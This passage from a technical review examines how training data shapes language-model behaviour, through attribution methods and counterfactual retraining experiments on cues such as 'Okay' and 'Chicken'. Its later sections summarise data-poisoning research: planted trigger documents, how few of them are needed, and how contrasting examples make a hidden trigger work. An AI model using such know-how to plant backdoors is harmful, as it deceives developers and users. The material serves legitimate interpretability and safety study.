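Li and colleagues give several reasons for the failure. When the Hessian has little curvature in most directions, adding λI makes its inverse nearly the same in every direction. The formula then does little more than compare gradients, which would explain why versions with and without the Hessian performed alike. They also note that harmless and harmful training data moved the weights equally far, although only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This objection is weaker, because the formula depends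 on which way the weights move as well as how far. They did not test EK-FAC, a more accurate approximation of the Hessian that might have worked better.

Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC on four models with between one and seven billion parameters. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples changed the behaviour much more than rewriting the answers in randomly chosen examples. The ranking was evidently useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though it did not reliably predict the effects of reweighting them.

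### Searching by concept instead of by answer

Another weakness of influence functions is that they often give higher scores to documents that share words with the test answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Influence* that keyword search can do about as well as influence functions at finding the sources of facts. Shared words are a poor guide to the sources of a behaviour such as flattery, which has no fixed vocabulary.

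Their alternative keeps the formula but replaces the gradient of a single answer with the gradient of a concept, which they represent as a direction in the model's internal activations. One way to find such a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates activations with some property from those without it. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features people can often interpret.

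To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on several datasets known to produce malicious behaviour, then retrained it on selected parts of each. A language model classified about 1% of the answers as malicious after training on a full set of insecure programs, and about 10% after training on only the most influential examples. The selected examples can therefore produce the behaviour without the rest of the set. Faster versions of the ranking method that only compare activations did about as well with less than a twentieth of the computation, but they worked less well when the training data and test prompts came from very different domains.

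Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) tests a similar method on a problem that arose by accident. Olmo 2 7B became more willing to comply with some harmful requests during a stage of post-training that uses pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. The researchers took prompts on which the model had changed its response, subtracted the activations for the old response from those for the new one, and averaged the differences. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected answers matched the direction of that average.

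Retraining without the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, a larger reduction than from removing as many pairs chosen by a gradient-based method or by a language model acting as judge. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. But both alternatives did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs they tried. The probe may be better at finding a large group of relevant pairs than at ranking the most important ones first.

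A more elaborate method can also be harder to trust. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) first builds a simple model of refusal from 75 interpretable features, then estimates how a training step on each example would change it. Retraining without the flagged examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. But the attributions explain the language model's refusals only to the extent that the simple model matches them, and it predicted refusal only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (69.6% against 68.0% on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts).

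### Comparing hidden states

Wang and colleagues used another activation-based search to see which kinds of training text Olmo's answers resemble. A hidden state is the vector a model computes for a token at a given layer, and it reflects that token and everything before it. The researchers collected 48,496 hidden states from layer 24 of the model's 32 layers, using 12,738 training documents, and grouped the documents by source, such as reasoning traces, expository mathematics and web pages.

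They then took states from the model's answers, at the end of the cue and at every eighth token after that. For each one they found the ten training states with the highest cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their length. If seven of the ten nearest neighbours come from reasoning traces, the traces have a neighbour share of 70%. Right after the standard cue ("Okay" following a full stop and a blank line), their share was 92%, compared with 59% without a cue. About a thousand tokens later, it was 71%, compared with 64% without a cue. The opening "To" moved the states towards expository mathematics, which matches its textbook style.

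The method takes little compute, since the model only processes a sample of documents and no gradients are needed. Its results also reflect a change that we know came from the data. After "Chicken", 36% of neighbours came from reasoning traces in the model trained on the base mix, compared with 79% in the model trained on the "chicken" edit, about the same as after "Okay".

But a neighbour is only a document whose states resemble the model's. A model that writes like a reasoning trace will have states like those of a reasoning trace, wherever it learned to write that way. The sample also contains about the same number of documents from each group, whatever the group's share of the training data, so a group's share of the neighbours doesn't measure its share of responsibility. The resemblance can also be brief. In ordinary web text, 79% of the neighbours at an "Okay" that opened a paragraph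 came from reasoning traces, but only 5% did eight tokens later.

### The same neighbours, different behaviour

An experiment on refusal shows that such a resemblance can easily mislead. Wang and colleagues gave the base model 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that use similar language, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). They tried several openings, including the standard reasoning cue and another form of "Okay" that differs only in spacing and punctuation. A separate model judged the responses.

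| Opening | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful responses to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| "Okay", standard cue | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| "Okay", other form | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |

The apology made the model refuse nearly everything. The standard cue made it more selective, and in the printed examples the model considers what the user is asking before it responds. With the other form of "Okay", the model refused fewer unsafe requests and gave far more harmful responses than with no cue.

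Yet both forms of "Okay" moved the hidden states towards reasoning traces on average. From the neighbours alone, a researcher might have attributed both effects to the same documents and expected the same behaviour. But averaging over the whole response hid a difference between the two forms. At the end of the standard cue, all the nearest neighbours came from reasoning traces, compared with a quarter for the other form. A smaller difference persisted through the rest of the response.

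Even the more detailed comparison does not show where either effect came from. Wang and colleagues edited no training data in this part of their study, and the standard cue's benefit did not carry over to two Qwen3 base models. Perhaps Olmo learned selective refusal from passages in its training traces where another model assesses whether a request is harmful. A researcher could test this by removing those passages, keeping the word "Okay" in the traces, and retraining.

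## Choosing the edit and setting up the retraining

A search for suspect documents produces a guess about what in them affects the model's behaviour. To test the guess, a researcher must choose what to change, where in training to restart, and how to keep everything else the same. Nadkarni and colleagues organise these choices into three stages: select test items, match documents to them, and edit those documents before retraining.

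### The recipe

The recipe needs a series of checkpoints. Let Mₜ be the model at checkpoint t, and let Dₜ be all the text it has trained on since the previous checkpoint, Mₜ₋₁. Suppose we hypothesize that a model learns the capital of France from documents that mention both "Paris" and "France".

1. Select the test items that show the behaviour. A function f_sel equals 1 for such an item and 0 for any other. Here the item is "The capital city of France is", and f_sel equals 1 if Mₜ is the first checkpoint to rank "Paris" above the other candidate answers and later checkpoints continue to do so.
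2. Match documents to the items. A function g_match equals 1 if a document in Dₜ mentions both "Paris" and "France". With many items, the researcher marks every document that matches at least one of them.
3. Edit the marked documents. A function g_int turns each marked document into its edited version. It might change only the word "Paris", or it might replace the whole document with one about something else. The other documents stay as they were, and the result is the edited data D′ₜ.

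The researcher then loads Mₜ₋₁ and trains it on D′ₜ instead of Dₜ to get a counterfactual checkpoint, M′ₜ. The effect of the edit is the difference in accuracy between M′ₜ and Mₜ on the selected items.

The first stage's condition about later checkpoints excludes lucky guesses. For the smaller of their two models, which has one billion parameters, Nadkarni and colleagues counted a fact as learned only if the model still answered correctly up to step 10,000. They also preferred points in training where the model learned many facts at once, because estimates from small sets are noisy. Even so, their sets for edits of the Paris-and-France kind ranged from 62 to 367 facts.

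The original model got all the selected items right, partly by chance, so any new run will get some of them wrong. On the selected multiple-choice questions, the original checkpoint scored 100% by construction, while reruns on unedited data averaged between 78% and 90%. The fair comparison for a model retrained on edited data is therefore a rerun on unedited data, not the original checkpoint.

The researchers also tracked accuracy on all the items they had not selected. It hardly changed, which suggests that the edit had not simply damaged the model. When they did the reverse and moved matching documents forward from the next stretch of data, the model learned more of the corresponding facts early.

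### What each kind of edit tests

The third stage leaves the most freedom. The table compares five kinds of edit.

| Edit | Hypothesis it tests | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete documents | The behaviour depends on something in them | Amount of text, balance of topics, word frequencies |
| Replace them with unrelated documents | The same | Balance of topics, word frequencies |
| Rename a word | The surrounding text gives the word its effect | Frequencies of both words, including in ordinary uses |
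| Attach a word to other text | A new association can displace the old one | Frequencies of the word and of whatever it replaces |
| Rewrite a response | The answer matters, given the same question | Length and style of the answers |

Deleting documents is the crudest edit. Nadkarni and colleagues cite an experiment that removed every document in which key terms from a set of questions occurred together, about 30% of the pretraining data, before training a model from scratch. A model trained on about 30% less text may do worse for that reason alone.

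Replacement avoids this problem. In the researchers' experiments, over 96% of the replacement documents had exactly as many tokens as the originals. But replacing a document with an unrelated one also removes its topic. If documents about gardening replace documents about Paris, the model trains on less text about capital cities in general. To check whether this mattered, the researchers tried replacements that expressed the same kind of relation, such as a country and its capital, without the particular pair of names. The effect was similar, so it came mainly from removing the pair rather than the topic.

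Changing single words leaves nearly all of the text alone, though it can still disturb word frequencies. Nadkarni and colleagues measured this disturbance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(w) and Q(w) are the frequencies of token w before and after the edit, and A(w) is their average, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w)/A(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w)/A(w)]

The divergence is 0 when the token frequencies are identical and 1 when the two texts have no tokens in common. In one experiment on gender bias, the researchers swapped pronouns in documents that mention certain professions. This changed only 0.6% of the tokens but produced a divergence of 0.021. Replacing whole documents to separate pairs such as "Paris" and "France" changed up to 8.5% of the tokens, with a divergence of at most 0.017. The smaller edit had the larger divergence because pronouns are very common and the swap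 moved them all in one direction, whereas two unrelated documents still share most of their common words.

Renaming suits the question about "Okay" because it changes only the word and keeps the reasoning around it. For Olmo-3-7B, Wang and colleagues replaced every whole-word occurrence of "okay" in the 10-billion-token sample with "chicken", matching capitalization. After retraining on this rename mix, accuracy with "Chicken" shows whether the text around "okay" can give an arbitrary word the same effect, while accuracy with "Okay" shows whether that word must itself appear in mid-training to have the effect.

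This edit also changes ordinary conversation in the data, where people now say "chicken" to agree. If "Chicken" becomes a cue, we cannot tell from this edit alone whether the reasoning traces or the other uses caused it. The edit for SmolLM3-3B was narrower. The researchers changed only 1,371 trace openings and 124 paragraph openings inside traces, so any new effect of "Chicken" must come from those 1,495 places. Their search had selected "The" as the cue for this model, but they left it unedited because it is so common in ordinary prose.

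To attach "Okay" to different text, Wang and colleagues started from the rename mix and changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in short question-and-answer documents. In the resulting redirect mix, "Okay" introduces a question instead of a train of thought. The redirect mix is best compared with the rename mix, since the two differ only in these labels. The edit also makes "Question:" rarer, so a change in how the model poses questions would be hard to interpret. For SmolLM3-3B, the edit changed 43,908 labels, about 29 for every word the researchers had renamed.

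When the training data pair requests with answers, as in fine-tuning, researchers can rewrite the answers. Luo and colleagues kept each selected request and replaced its answer with one that either declined or gave a definite reply. They drew the new answers from a pool of different wordings so that the model would not just learn a stock phrase. Their comparison with randomly chosen examples separates the effect of rewriting the answers from the effect of choosing which examples to rewrite.

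A narrow edit supports a more precise conclusion, but it may be too small to change anything. If it fails, the researcher can't easily tell whether the hypothesis was wrong or the edit was too weak. Running a broad edit alongside the narrow one can help. Nadkarni and colleagues did this by also replacing every document that mentioned either "Paris" or "France", which made up between 28% and 53% of all tokens. Unlike the narrow edit, this suppressed the learning completely, so the cause lay somewhere in the wider set of documents.

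### Where to start again

The edit can change only the data the model trains on after the starting checkpoint. Whatever the model learned before that checkpoint stays in its weights.

Wang and colleagues started Olmo-3-7B from its last pretraining checkpoint, at step 1,413,814, so that retraining began before the model had been trained on the reasoning traces in the mid-training data. For the same reason, they started SmolLM3-3B from the last checkpoint before its final stage. The edit therefore covers all the traces either model is trained on, at least within the shorter run.

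The edit does not apply to the pretraining data. Since "Okay" already improved accuracy at the starting checkpoint, part of its effect must come from pretraining. These runs can show what mid-training adds to this effect, but finding its origin would require editing data from much earlier in training.

Retraining from an earlier point in training lets the edit affect more of the data, but it takes more compute and leaves the model weaker if the run is short. Nadkarni and colleagues could start very early because models learn simple facts early. Their seven-billion-parameter model had learned at least 80% of its facts by step 3,000, and they retrained it from step 2,000 or 3,000 for only 150 steps at a time. A model at that stage could hardly solve competition mathematics, so the same starting point would be useless for studying a reasoning cue.

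Even for facts, the checkpoint where retraining starts limits what the experiment can show. Accuracy stayed high after the edit, possibly because the model had already been trained on text about Paris and France before the edited stretch began. Testing this would require starting from an earlier checkpoint and editing more of the data.

### What has to stay the same

The edited and unedited runs should share their optimiser state, learning-rate schedule and number of documents, as well as the checkpoint, document order and random seed. Wang and colleagues' two setups show what this involves.

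| | Olmo-3-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | End of pretraining | Last before the final stage |
| Training text | 10 billion tokens, read once | 2 billion tokens, read once |
| Steps | 4,769 | 1,907 |
| Tokens per step | 2,097,152 | 1,048,576 |
| Length of each training sequence | 8,192 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Optimiser | AdamW, with the developers' recipe | AdamW, started afresh |
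| Learning rate | Starts at 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ and falls by a tenth | Rises to 10⁻⁴, then falls to 10⁻⁵ |

AdamW, a standard optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the gradient at the current step, it updates them as

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the weight by an amount proportional to m/√v. The averages smooth out the randomness of individual batches and give each weight a suitable step size.

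SmolLM3-3B's developers had not released the averages, so the researchers started with empty ones, which probably did little harm. At the researchers' β₂ of 0.95, an inherited v would have kept a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, after the first 100 of the run's 1,907 steps. The researchers also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2% of the run.

The learning rate is harder to handle, because developers plan its schedule for a run of a certain length. Wang and colleagues kept Olmo's schedule for 100 billion tokens and stopped after the first tenth. Each step therefore had the same learning rate as in the full run, but training ended with the rate still at 90% of its starting value. Models usually improve as the rate falls towards zero, so stopping early probably contributes to the low accuracy of the short runs. The researchers instead fitted the whole decline into 2 billion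 tokens for SmolLM3-3B.

*KletterMix* (2026) describes a similar choice in a study of German training data. Its experiments start from the same Olmo checkpoint and train for 12 billion tokens, but with a fresh optimiser and a learning rate that falls to zero. The five runs differ only in how much of one dataset they replace with another. Each design allows valid comparisons among its own runs, but not with runs from the other design, even though both start from the same weights.

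The number of documents matters because adding or removing any shifts the rest. For SmolLM3-3B, all three mixes contained the same 1,728,856 documents in the same order. When the researchers increased the share of reasoning traces from 0.55% to 10% of the tokens, the number of documents fell to 1,550,301. The old unedited model was no longer a proper baseline, so they also trained a new one on this mix.

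### Why to edit the text before tokenising it

Training data reach the model as tokens, so a researcher could replace the tokens directly. Wang and colleagues instead edited the text and then tokenised it, which is safer.

One problem with editing tokens directly is that the same word can correspond to different tokens. "Okay" at the start of a line, "okay" after a space and "Okay" after a space can all be different tokens, and a token-level edit would have to find every one. A replacement word may also consist of several tokens. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers replaced "alright" with "duck". At the start of a paragraph, "Alright" is one token, while "Duck" is split into "D" and "uck". Tokenising the edited text produces the same tokens that the model will receive when a researcher supplies "Duck" as an opening. With a hand-made token edit, a researcher could easily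 train the model on one sequence and test it on another.

The other reason to edit before tokenising is that replacements can change the length of the text. Developers usually join documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result into sequences of fixed length. If a replacement is one token longer than the original, everything after it moves along by one token. In a hypothetical corpus with 20,000 such replacements, text near the end would move by 20,000 tokens, which is more than two sequences of 8,192. Editing before tokenising means that the sequences are cut from the edited text, so no document has to be truncated to fit a longer replacement.

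The shift itself remains, and it slightly weakens the claim that two runs share the same data order. *OLMo* describes cutting the stream into sequences and then shuffling them, so a passage that moves into the next sequence may appear at a completely different point in training. This is unlikely to explain a large, specific effect such as that of "Chicken", but it could matter for a small one.

Nadkarni and colleagues avoided most of the shift by matching token counts. In the few cases where the new document was too long, they moved the rest of that sequence along and cut off its end, so that later sequences stayed aligned. Matching token counts is easier when replacing whole documents, because there are many to choose from. A researcher who renames a word can get close to the same result by choosing a new word with the same number of tokens as the old one.

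### What a run costs

Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training for the larger Olmo 3 model twice in parallel, using 512 H100 chips for each run, in about a day and a half including evaluation. At their price of $2 per chip-hour, each run of 100 billion tokens cost at most about $37,000. If cost is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, a run of 10 billion tokens on the seven-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $800.

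That difference determines how many hypotheses a researcher can test. Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B on six versions of the 10-billion-token sample: the base mix, two edits for "okay", two for "alright", and one that replaced the phrase "step by step" with "duck duck goose". Together these runs used less text than one full mid-training run. The researchers then ran only the "chicken" edit at full length, over 47,684 steps. They compared the result with the developers' own checkpoint from the end of mid-training, so they didn't need a second long run.

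A short run that shows no effect is less informative than one that does, because some behaviours may need more training to appear.

### Many experiments in one run

Some questions require training from scratch, for example how much a model forgets over all of pretraining. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, propose running many experiments in a single training run to reduce the computation needed. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on 210 billion tokens with ten experiments in the data, which together changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the total. Training took 15 days on eight H100 chips, and ten separate runs would have taken ten times as much computation.

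In one experiment, the researchers taught the model to repeat its prompt whenever it met a rare character written ten times in a row, which makes that string a trigger in the sense used here. In another, they added invented facts to the training data. Every 1,000 steps, a program checked the probability the model assigned to these facts and changed how often they would appear next. By the end of training, the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly.

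Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had each used separate runs, and all five reproduced the main findings. The edited model scored 55.15% on benchmark questions that the experiments had not touched, close to the unmodified model's 55.51%. Both models started from the same weights and, apart from the edits, trained on the same batches.

The saving depends on the experiments not affecting one another. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i when the run contains the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if, for every i and every set T of other experiments,

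Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

If this holds, the difference between the combined run and an unmodified run gives the effect of each experiment. Checking every combination would take far more runs than the method saves, so they propose an approximate test that a researcher can carry out before the main run:

1. Take an intermediate checkpoint of a similar model. They used one that had read about 210 billion tokens.
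2. Train it for 100 steps with the data of a single experiment, j, in place of about 1% of the normal data.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments and subtract their values without any edit. This gives one row of a table, with the entry Yᵢ({j}) − Yᵢ(∅) for each outcome i.
4. Repeat the procedure for every experiment. The diagonal entries show what each experiment does to its own outcome, and the other entries show interference.
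5. Add a final row from a run that contains all the experiments at once, and compare it with the diagonal.

To judge whether an entry is more than noise, they trained the checkpoint for 2,000 steps without any edits and measured each outcome every 100 steps. For each outcome, they made the interval twice as wide as the range of its 20 values. They describe this as a valid 95% interval if the 20 values are independent draws. That assumption is generous, because the measurements come from one continuous run.

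The test does detect interference where we would expect it. When the "experiments" were sets of benchmark questions with answers, training on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The test found no significant interference for the experiments in the actual run, and the results were similar with a later checkpoint and with 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

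Retraining from an intermediate checkpoint could not cover all ten experiments. One tested whether a model can complete a passage word for word if that passage never appears in its training data. This requires keeping certain texts out for the entire run, but the intermediate checkpoint had already been trained on them, so leaving them out for another 100 steps would change nothing. The same difficulty applies to any behaviour that builds up slowly or depends on what is missing from the data.

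The test covers each experiment alone and all of them together, but not smaller groups, so it would miss two interactions that cancel out in the full set. 100 steps may also be too few to reveal interference that develops over 100,000.

Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours or change a large part of the data. Both warnings apply to reasoning cues. The "chicken" and "duck" edits alter openings in the same collection of traces, and both are evaluated by accuracy on the same mathematics problems. If they shared a run, a change in accuracy measured without any cue could come from either edit. A reasoning cue could more safely share a run with an unrelated experiment, such as one on invented facts, if the test found no interference between them.

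## Giving an arbitrary word the effect of a cue

If training data gave "Okay" its effect, similar data should give the same effect to a word that never had it. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B on the rename mix, in which "chicken" replaces every whole-word "okay", and compared it with the same model trained on the base mix. They then started each answer with a full stop, a blank line and "Chicken".

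Accuracy with this opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2% on MATH-500 and from 2.2% to 60.6% on GSM8K. The table gives pass@1 in per cent. OlympiadBench is another set of competition problems.

| Benchmark | "Chicken", base mix | "Chicken", rename mix | "Okay", rename mix | No cue, rename mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2.4 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 |
| GSM8K | 2.2 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| AMC 23 | 1.9 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
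| OlympiadBench | 1.1 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| HumanEval | 9.8 | 31.7 | 34.2 | 29.4 |

After the edit, "Chicken" works about as well as "Okay" on most of the mathematics benchmarks, and somewhat less well on GSM8K. The result does not seem to depend on the prompt's wording. With a shorter prompt that asks for the answer in a box, the edit raised accuracy with "Chicken" on MATH-500 from 9.7% to 37.7%.

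The rise of 34.8 points on MATH-500 overstates how much "Chicken" now helps. In the base-mix model, the word lowered accuracy below the 13.8% reached without a cue, so some of the rise comes from removing that harm. In the rename-mix model, accuracy is 13.9 points higher with "Chicken" than without a cue, and accuracy without a cue also rose after the edit. On programming, nearly all of the rise comes from removing the harm, because accuracy with "Chicken" ends up only 2.3 points higher than without a cue.

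### What the model writes after the word

The edit raised the probability of a comma right after "Chicken" from 0.02 in the base-mix model to 0.99 in the rename-mix model. There, the most likely text after the comma is "let's see", just as it is after "Okay".

One of the test problems asks for the factors of ab + 5b + 2a + 10. The solution is to group the terms:

ab + 5b + 2a + 10 = b(a + 5) + 2(a + 5) = (a + 5)(b + 2)

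When the base-mix model has to start with "Chicken", it writes that chicken nuggets are sold in sets of 6, 9 or 12, works on this invented problem and answers 18. The rename-mix model writes "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression", finds (a + 5) in both groups and gets the right answer. Each answer is the first of 32 samples, so the researchers did not choose them for being striking.

The nugget problem is a well-known kind of puzzle about which totals you can make from boxes of fixed sizes. So before the edit, the model already had associations with "Chicken" as an opening, and after a mathematics problem they led it to a different mathematics problem. The word is arbitrary in that it has nothing to do with careful reasoning, but the model had still learned a good deal about what follows it, and the new data had to outweigh that.

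### The full-length run

In the run on all 100 billion tokens, accuracy with "Chicken" was 76.9%, compared with 18.2% in the developers' unedited checkpoint. The edited model scored 75.1% with "Okay" and 58.2% with no cue.

More training did not remove the new cue's effect. The advantage of "Chicken" over no cue was larger than in the short run, at 18.7 points. This was a single run, but a difference of nearly 59 points is far too large to attribute to chance.

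### What "chicken" still means elsewhere

The rename mix still contains all the original uses of the word "chicken", in recipes, stories and text about farms. To see how the model handled these ordinary uses after training, the researchers wrote 20 short contexts for each of four settings and had the model continue them with its most probable tokens.

"Chicken" keeps its meaning when it is the object of a sentence or appears in a definition. After "A chicken is a", the rename-mix model continues with "bird that belongs to the family of Galliformes". After "She roasted the chicken", it continues with text about a salad and a sauce.

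"Chicken" began deliberative text at the start of a paragraph, even with no problem before it, and in about half of the cases where it opened a sentence within a paragraph. After "Dinner was almost ready. Chicken", the base-mix model continues "was on the grill", while the rename-mix model writes ", I'm going to go get my coat". The rename-mix model also writes about going to get a coat when "Okay" is in the same place. This continuation is conversational and contains no reasoning. "Chicken" has acquired the conversational uses of "okay" as well as its use at the start of reasoning traces, as we would expect from an edit that replaced the word everywhere.

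A simple calculation shows why the effect depends on position. Let h be the text before the word, and let Nₒ(h) and N_c(h) be the number of times that "okay" and "chicken" follow h in the original data. A model that exactly reproduced the proportions in the renamed data would continue "chicken" with text y with probability

p′(y | h, chicken) = [Nₒ(h) p(y | h, okay) + N_c(h) p(y | h, chicken)] / [Nₒ(h) + N_c(h)]

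The probabilities on the right are from the original data. Suppose that "Okay" opens the answer to a mathematics problem 999 times for every time that "Chicken" does. After the edit, 99.9% of what follows "Chicken" in that position is text that used to follow "Okay". The original data never have "okay" after "She roasted the", so nothing changes there. The effect at the start of a sentence in a story is between these two extremes, because either word could plausibly appear there. Real models generalise across contexts and don't keep separate counts for each one, but the pattern in the 80 test contexts roughly matches the formula.

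If someone deliberately makes an ordinary word a cue, the new behaviour will also appear in ordinary text wherever the contexts overlap.

### How much data has to change

The Olmo edit changed every "okay" in the data, so it doesn't show how many changes were necessary. The edits for SmolLM3-3B were narrower, changing only openings within the reasoning traces, and are more informative because the researchers counted the changes. They ran the "chicken" edit at two levels of reasoning data, and at the higher level they also replaced "Alright" with "Duck". The scores are percentages on MATH-500.

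| New word | Traces' share of training tokens | Trace openings edited | New word, before | New word, after | Original word, after | No cue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chicken" | 0.55% | 1,371 | 1.1 | 11.7 | 19.0 | 5.9 |
| "Duck" | 10% | 2,340 | 2.9 | 14.1 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| "Chicken" | 10% | 25,510 | 1.4 | 25.8 | 25.9 | 8.7 |

With just under 1,400 edited openings in a training run on 1.7 million documents, "Chicken" doubled accuracy relative to no cue but was less effective than "Okay". With 25,510 edited openings, the two words were equally effective.

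It would be a mistake to read the two "Chicken" rows as a measure of what more edits do. The number of edits went up because the researchers increased the share of reasoning traces, and more traces improve the model's reasoning after any opening. Between the two unedited models, accuracy with "Okay" rose from 19.3% to 25.1%. One way to allow for this is to ask how far the new word has come from the no-cue score towards the score of the word it replaced, with all three measured on the same model:

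recovery = (new word − no cue) / (original word − no cue)

This gives 44% for "Chicken" with 1,371 edited openings, 40% for "Duck" with 2,340 and 99% for "Chicken" with 25,510. So the general improvement in reasoning can't fully explain the effect of the larger edit.

The share of traces is the same for "Duck" and the second "Chicken" run, but the words differ. "Duck" is two tokens at the start of a paragraph, and the model had to learn its effect from data where most traces still opened with "Okay". The results for Olmo suggest that the word itself is not the main problem. Replacing every "alright" with "duck" in Olmo's data raised accuracy with "Duck" from 4.6% to 35.3%, a recovery of 88%, compared with 93% for "Chicken". The small number of edits is therefore the likelier reason for the weak "Duck" cue in SmolLM3. But the Olmo edit also changed every "alright" outside the traces, so the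 comparison is loose. A clean test would keep the traces fixed and put the same new word in the openings of random subsets of several sizes.

In SmolLM3's traces, the edited word comes right after a marker that opens the reasoning, but the test put "Chicken" after a blank line. The model either generalized the association to a new position or learned it from the much smaller number of edited paragraph openings inside the traces (124 in the smaller edit). With the larger share of traces edited, the researchers also tested "Chicken" after the marker, where accuracy rose from 11.6% to 23.8%. The edit helped less there, apparently because the marker already made the unedited model reason to some extent, whatever word came next.

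Work on planted triggers gives a fairly direct answer to whether the number of edits or their share of the data matters more. A trigger is a cue whose effect someone has deliberately created by editing training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of several sizes from scratch on data with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered through it. Each planted document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 250 documents made up a smaller share of a larger model's data. For two of the sizes, the researchers also halved and doubled the ordinary data.

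Whether the trigger worked depended mainly on the number of planted documents and much less on their share of the training data. The same was true of a second trigger, which made the model switch languages. If reasoning cues behave similarly, the 1,371 openings might have had about the same effect in a far longer training run. That is a natural guess, but I would not rely on it too heavily, because producing gibberish takes no skill and the trigger had no everyday uses to compete with.

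### The data around the trigger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a trigger worked only after they added examples that did not contain it.

In their main experiment, they told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only responses that were plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. (Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself this way, even from data unrelated to the trait.) The new model never answered ordinary questions in German. But after they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names. Training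 on twenty times as many Michael lists, without the others, made it answer in German at most 4% of the time.

Their explanation is that the first dataset cannot tell the model what to associate with German. Every example contains both the name and the number task. A simplified version of their regression model shows what happens next. Let the predicted tendency to use German be

s·a·(number task) + b·(Michael)

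where each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, a and b are weights, and s is how prominent the task is compared with the name. Training tries to bring the total to 1 while keeping a² + b² small. The cheapest solution has a and b in the ratio s to 1, so the two features contribute in the ratio s² to 1. If s is 3, the task accounts for 90% of the total and the name for 10%. An ordinary question has no number task in it, so only the 10% is left and the model answers in English. The added lists contain the task without the name, and their target is 0. They push a towards zero, and b has to grow to make up the difference.

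The rename mix has plenty of this contrast. It contains worked mathematics that does not open with "Chicken" and does not read like a reasoning trace, so the model can learn that the word marks the difference. A model trained only on renamed traces might reason after any opening, and "Chicken" would then hardly be a cue. The contrasting examples also have to be similar to the planted ones. Clarke and colleagues tried unrelated instruction data, and it did not produce the effect.

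### From an opening to an instruction

Another word can take the place of "Okay", perhaps unsurprisingly, since "Okay" doesn't describe how to solve a problem. But "think step by step" describes what the model should do. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the 10-billion-token sample and retrained Olmo-3-7B. They then put one instruction or the other in the first line of the prompt and let the model generate its own opening.

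| Instruction | MATH-500, base mix | MATH-500, edited mix | GSM8K, base mix | GSM8K, edited mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 12.2 | 14.9 | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| "Think duck duck goose" | 6.4 | 16.5 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

After the edit, the nonsensical instruction works at least as well as the sensible one. Removing the sensible instruction's phrase from the mid-training data did not make that instruction less effective, presumably because the model had learned it during pretraining.

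The effect is small, however. Even the best MATH-500 score in the table is about half the 31.9% that the base-mix model scores when its answer opens with "Okay". We also can't tell how much either phrase helps, because the experiment lacks a neutral instruction, such as "Think" on its own. "Duck duck goose" may have disrupted the unedited model's answers, and the edit may have stopped this by making the phrase familiar. That would explain most of the rise from 6.4% without any new tendency to reason. The other scores don't settle the matter. On HumanEval, the score with "duck duck goose" rose from 17.9% to 24.2%, while the score with "step by step" stayed at 23%.

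### Meaning and association

Wang and colleagues take these results as a reason to study a prompt's associations in the training data as well as the meaning of its words. An instruction that the model seems to understand may work partly because similar text came before careful solutions in training.

One could reply that anyone who learned English from the rename mix would conclude that "chicken" has two senses, a bird and a way of saying "all right". On the many accounts of language that equate a word's meaning with its use, the edit gave "chicken" a new meaning, and the model understood it.

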